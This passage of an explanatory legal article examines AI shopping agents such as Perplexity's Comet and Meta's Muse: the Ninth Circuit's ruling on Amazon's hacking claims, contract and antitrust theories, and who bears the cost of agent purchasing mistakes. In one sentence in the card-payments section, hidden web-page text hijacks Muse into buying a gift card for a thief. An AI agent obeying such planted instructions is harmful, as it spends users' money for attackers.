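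The ruling is convincing about which computer sends the requests, but less so about who makes the choices, since those in step 3 are made on Perplexity's servers. That matters more under the California law, because a company that sends every instruction could reasonably be said to cause the access. The judges acknowledged that the state law is broader but reached the same result under it.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision and stressed that it is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left tort claims open and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

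### Why Muse is more exposed than Comet

Meta can't rely on this decision as easily as Perplexity can. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so a computer that Meta provides contacts Amazon directly. Wilson Sonsini advises agent makers to avoid this kind of connection.

If a court found that Meta was accessing Amazon's store, *Power Ventures* would become relevant again, because Amazon has both refused Meta and blocked Muse. Meta would then have to argue for a narrow reading of a precedent it won when it was still called Facebook.

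Meta could reasonably reply that each user has a separate virtual machine and tells it where to go, so the user is the one who enters Amazon's store. It could draw on *Cablevision*, a copyright case that the law professor Eric Goldman recalls in a comment on McCarthy's post. A cable company stored customers' recordings on its own machines, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. No court appears to have decided this question for a shopping agent, and Amazon doesn't appear to have sued Meta.

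The same reasoning could be used against Amazon. If Buy for Me runs on Amazon's own servers, Amazon contacts merchants' websites directly, which Perplexity's servers did not do with Amazon's. A merchant that had refused Amazon access in writing could cite *Power Ventures*. But Buy for Me appears to check out as a guest, so Amazon could argue, as hiQ did, that it uses only pages open to everyone.

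### From hacking law to contract law

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports, and the court refused on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. If the disputed statement was about whether Perplexity's servers ever contacted Amazon's, the accusation could undermine the fact on which the appeal depended. There appears to have been no ruling on the amended complaint by early December.

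Contract law suits Amazon's complaint better than hacking law does, because Amazon only has to show that someone agreed to its rules for agents and broke them. Its customers clearly did agree, but Amazon could lose their business by suing them.

Amazon has more reason to pursue Perplexity than individual customers, but the case would be harder to win. Amazon has to show that Perplexity accepted the conditions itself or wrongly led customers to break them. The accounts from 2024 may help Amazon, since Perplexity presumably accepted its terms to open them. But Perplexity was using those accounts before Amazon's rules for agents are known to have been in force.

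Amazon could also try trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. eBay used it in 2000 to win an injunction against Bidder's Edge, whose software collected auction listings for people to compare. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court required proof that the interference had harmed the computer system itself or threatened to. An agent that opens a few pages for one customer would hardly slow Amazon's site, though Amazon might argue that millions of them would.

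If Amazon wins, it would get a court order against agents that get around its barriers, but it wouldn't have to remove those barriers if it lost. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity probably hadn't broken two anti-hacking laws, but it didn't give Comet a right to shop at Amazon.

### Competition law

Only competition law or a new statute could realistically force Amazon to admit agents. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have opened a case about the block, and Meta and Perplexity don't appear to have filed formal complaints. Perplexity came closest in its appeal, where it argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). But Perplexity was defending itself against the injunction, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the block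 breaks antitrust law.

A US antitrust claim would be difficult. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with. The main exception covers a company that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival in order to harm it, and Amazon had no such arrangement with Meta or Perplexity over shopping agents.

The agent's maker would also have to show that Amazon has monopoly power, which is hard when Amazon accounts for 9.3% of US consumer retail spending. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a much narrower market, "online superstores", when it sued Amazon in 2023. That suit is mainly about how Amazon treats sellers and prices, but if the FTC wins, a later plaintiff would find it easier to argue that Amazon has monopoly power.

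European law gives an agent's maker stronger grounds to challenge a refusal. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company may break competition law by refusing to let another company's app connect to a platform built for outside use, even if the app could survive without the connection. The dominant company can still refuse if connecting would endanger the platform's security, so Amazon's complaints about passwords would matter.

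The EU's Digital Markets Act also covers Amazon's marketplace. It requires Amazon to give customers, and any third party they authorize, continuous access to the customers' data. A European customer could use this to let an agent read their order history, but the law has no equivalent rule for placing orders. This isn't yet a pressing issue for Muse, which by late October had launched only in the United States and Canada.

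In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta's rules against rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those rules in Italy. These cases are the closest European regulators have come to the dispute over shopping agents. They would make it awkward for Meta to argue for open access in Europe, since they concern its own exclusion of rivals.

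The ACCESS Act, which three senators introduced in 2019, would have created something closer to a right to use an agent by letting people choose an outside service to manage their accounts on large platforms. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of social networks, and it didn't pass. For bank accounts, a 2010 law gives customers a right to their financial data, and a 2024 federal rule would have made banks share it with companies the customer authorizes. Regulators began reconsidering that rule in 2025. No comparable federal law covers store accounts.

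### An $80 mistake under a $100 limit

Suppose a customer asks Muse for a water filter that fits their refrigerator and lets it spend up to $100. Muse orders an $80 filter that fits only a different model, and the store delivers what Muse ordered.

The customer almost certainly has a binding contract with the store. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. UETA's official comments call an electronic agent a tool and say its user is generally responsible for the results. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. A federal law also recognizes contracts formed through electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable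 to the person being bound.

The Ninth Circuit also called Comet a tool, which protected Perplexity from Amazon's hacking claim. By the same reasoning, a mistake by Muse counts as the customer's own.

Under UETA, an individual can cancel an order if they made a mistake while dealing with the store's automated system and had no chance to prevent or correct it. This would cover someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. The customer must tell the store promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and get no benefit from the goods.

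This rule doesn't fit the filter order well, because Muse made the mistake and the customer never dealt with the store's system. Walmart's default approval step also gives the customer a chance to catch the error. A customer who had chosen a spending limit instead could argue that they never had that chance, but Walmart would reply that they had turned it down.

Ordinary contract law lets someone out of a contract over a one-sided mistake in a few situations, mainly if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. An order for a single $80 filter looks like any other, so Walmart would have no reason to suspect one. But if Muse sent Walmart the refrigerator's model number and Walmart wrongly labeled the filter as compatible, the mistake would be in Walmart's description, and the customer would have a good claim to a refund.

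### Card payments

Federal rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. The limit for debit cards is also $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, but it can rise to $500 or more after that.

These rules probably don't help with the filter. A payment is unauthorized if somebody without authority made it and the customer got no benefit from it. Under the official commentary, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative who then spends too much has to pay, unless the cardholder had already told the bank that the relative could no longer use the card. Muse is an easier case for the bank, because it stayed within the $100.

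A credit card customer can also dispute a charge for goods that the store didn't deliver as agreed, but this store delivered what Muse ordered. Another rule lets customers raise a complaint against the store with the card issuer, generally for purchases over $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of home. The $80 price is above the $50 minimum, but the customer still needs a valid complaint against the store.

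If hidden text on a web page hijacks Muse and makes it buy a gift card for a thief, however, the customer never authorized the purchase and gets nothing from it, so they would have a reasonable case for the $50 limit on liability. The bank might answer that the customer took the risk by giving Muse the power to pay. The rules were written long before shopping agents existed, and regulators don't appear to have said how they apply.

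### Returns and the final loss

The return policy is therefore the customer's most useful protection. Walmart has long accepted returns of most products within 90 days, and Amazon within 30. Walmart promises that customers can use its normal returns process, which works well here because it doesn't depend on who made the mistake. If the customer returns the unopened filter to a Walmart store, they lose some time and Walmart pays for shipping and restocking it.

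This protection comes from the store, because US federal law doesn't generally require retailers to take back a working product that the customer doesn't want. An independent seller on a retailer's site may have stricter terms. A customer who has opened the filter or missed the deadline may lose the whole $80. In the EU, customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for return shipping.

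The more important difference between Walmart's Agent Profiles and a browser agent is who answers for an order over the customer's spending limit. Walmart holds the limit itself, so it has no good excuse for charging $140 against a $100 limit without asking. If the customer gave the limit only to Muse, an ordinary store sees a valid sign-in and a normal $140 order. The store can reasonably expect payment, and the customer has to take the matter up with Meta. A single-use card number with a $100 ceiling would prevent the problem, if the customer's wallet offers one.

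| What goes wrong | Walmart, with a $100 limit in the Agent Profile | Browser agent using the customer's login |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the wrong $80 item | Customer, unless Walmart accepts a return | Customer, unless the store accepts a return |
| Agent spends $140 without approval | Probably Walmart | Probably the customer, who may have a claim against the agent's maker |
| Store describes the item wrongly | Walmart, or the independent seller | Store or independent seller |
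| Thief uses the agent's access to place an order | Mostly the bank or store, under the card rules | The same, but the customer may find it harder to prove |

The Agent Profile's separate order record would help a customer show whether they, Muse or a thief bought something. With a browser agent, the customer may lack that evidence. A customer who sends Muse to Amazon has also broken Amazon's conditions of use, which Amazon could mention if the customer asked for an exception to the return deadline.

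Who pays for a repeated mistake depends on whether Walmart's spending limit applies to each order or to the total. If Muse buys the wrong $80 filter twice under a per-order limit, the customer owes $160. If the limit is $100 in total, Walmart should have stopped the second order, and the customer would have a good argument that Walmart should pay for it.

Meta made the mistake possible but would probably pay nothing. AI companies usually don't promise that their consumer products' output is correct, and they limit what a customer can recover. OpenAI's standard US terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. That would cover the price of the filter, but the customer would first have to show that OpenAI was legally responsible. Under new EU product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, customers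 can't claim compensation for a purchase that is merely useless to them.

If returns are free, retailers bear much of the cost of agents' mistakes, even though the agents' makers are the ones who can fix them. Walmart could charge makers for unusually high returns or suspend their agents from the Gateway. A store that deals only with browser agents has no contract with their makers that would let it recover the money. Walmart doesn't appear to have said whether Meta must cover any of the cost when Muse buys the wrong thing.
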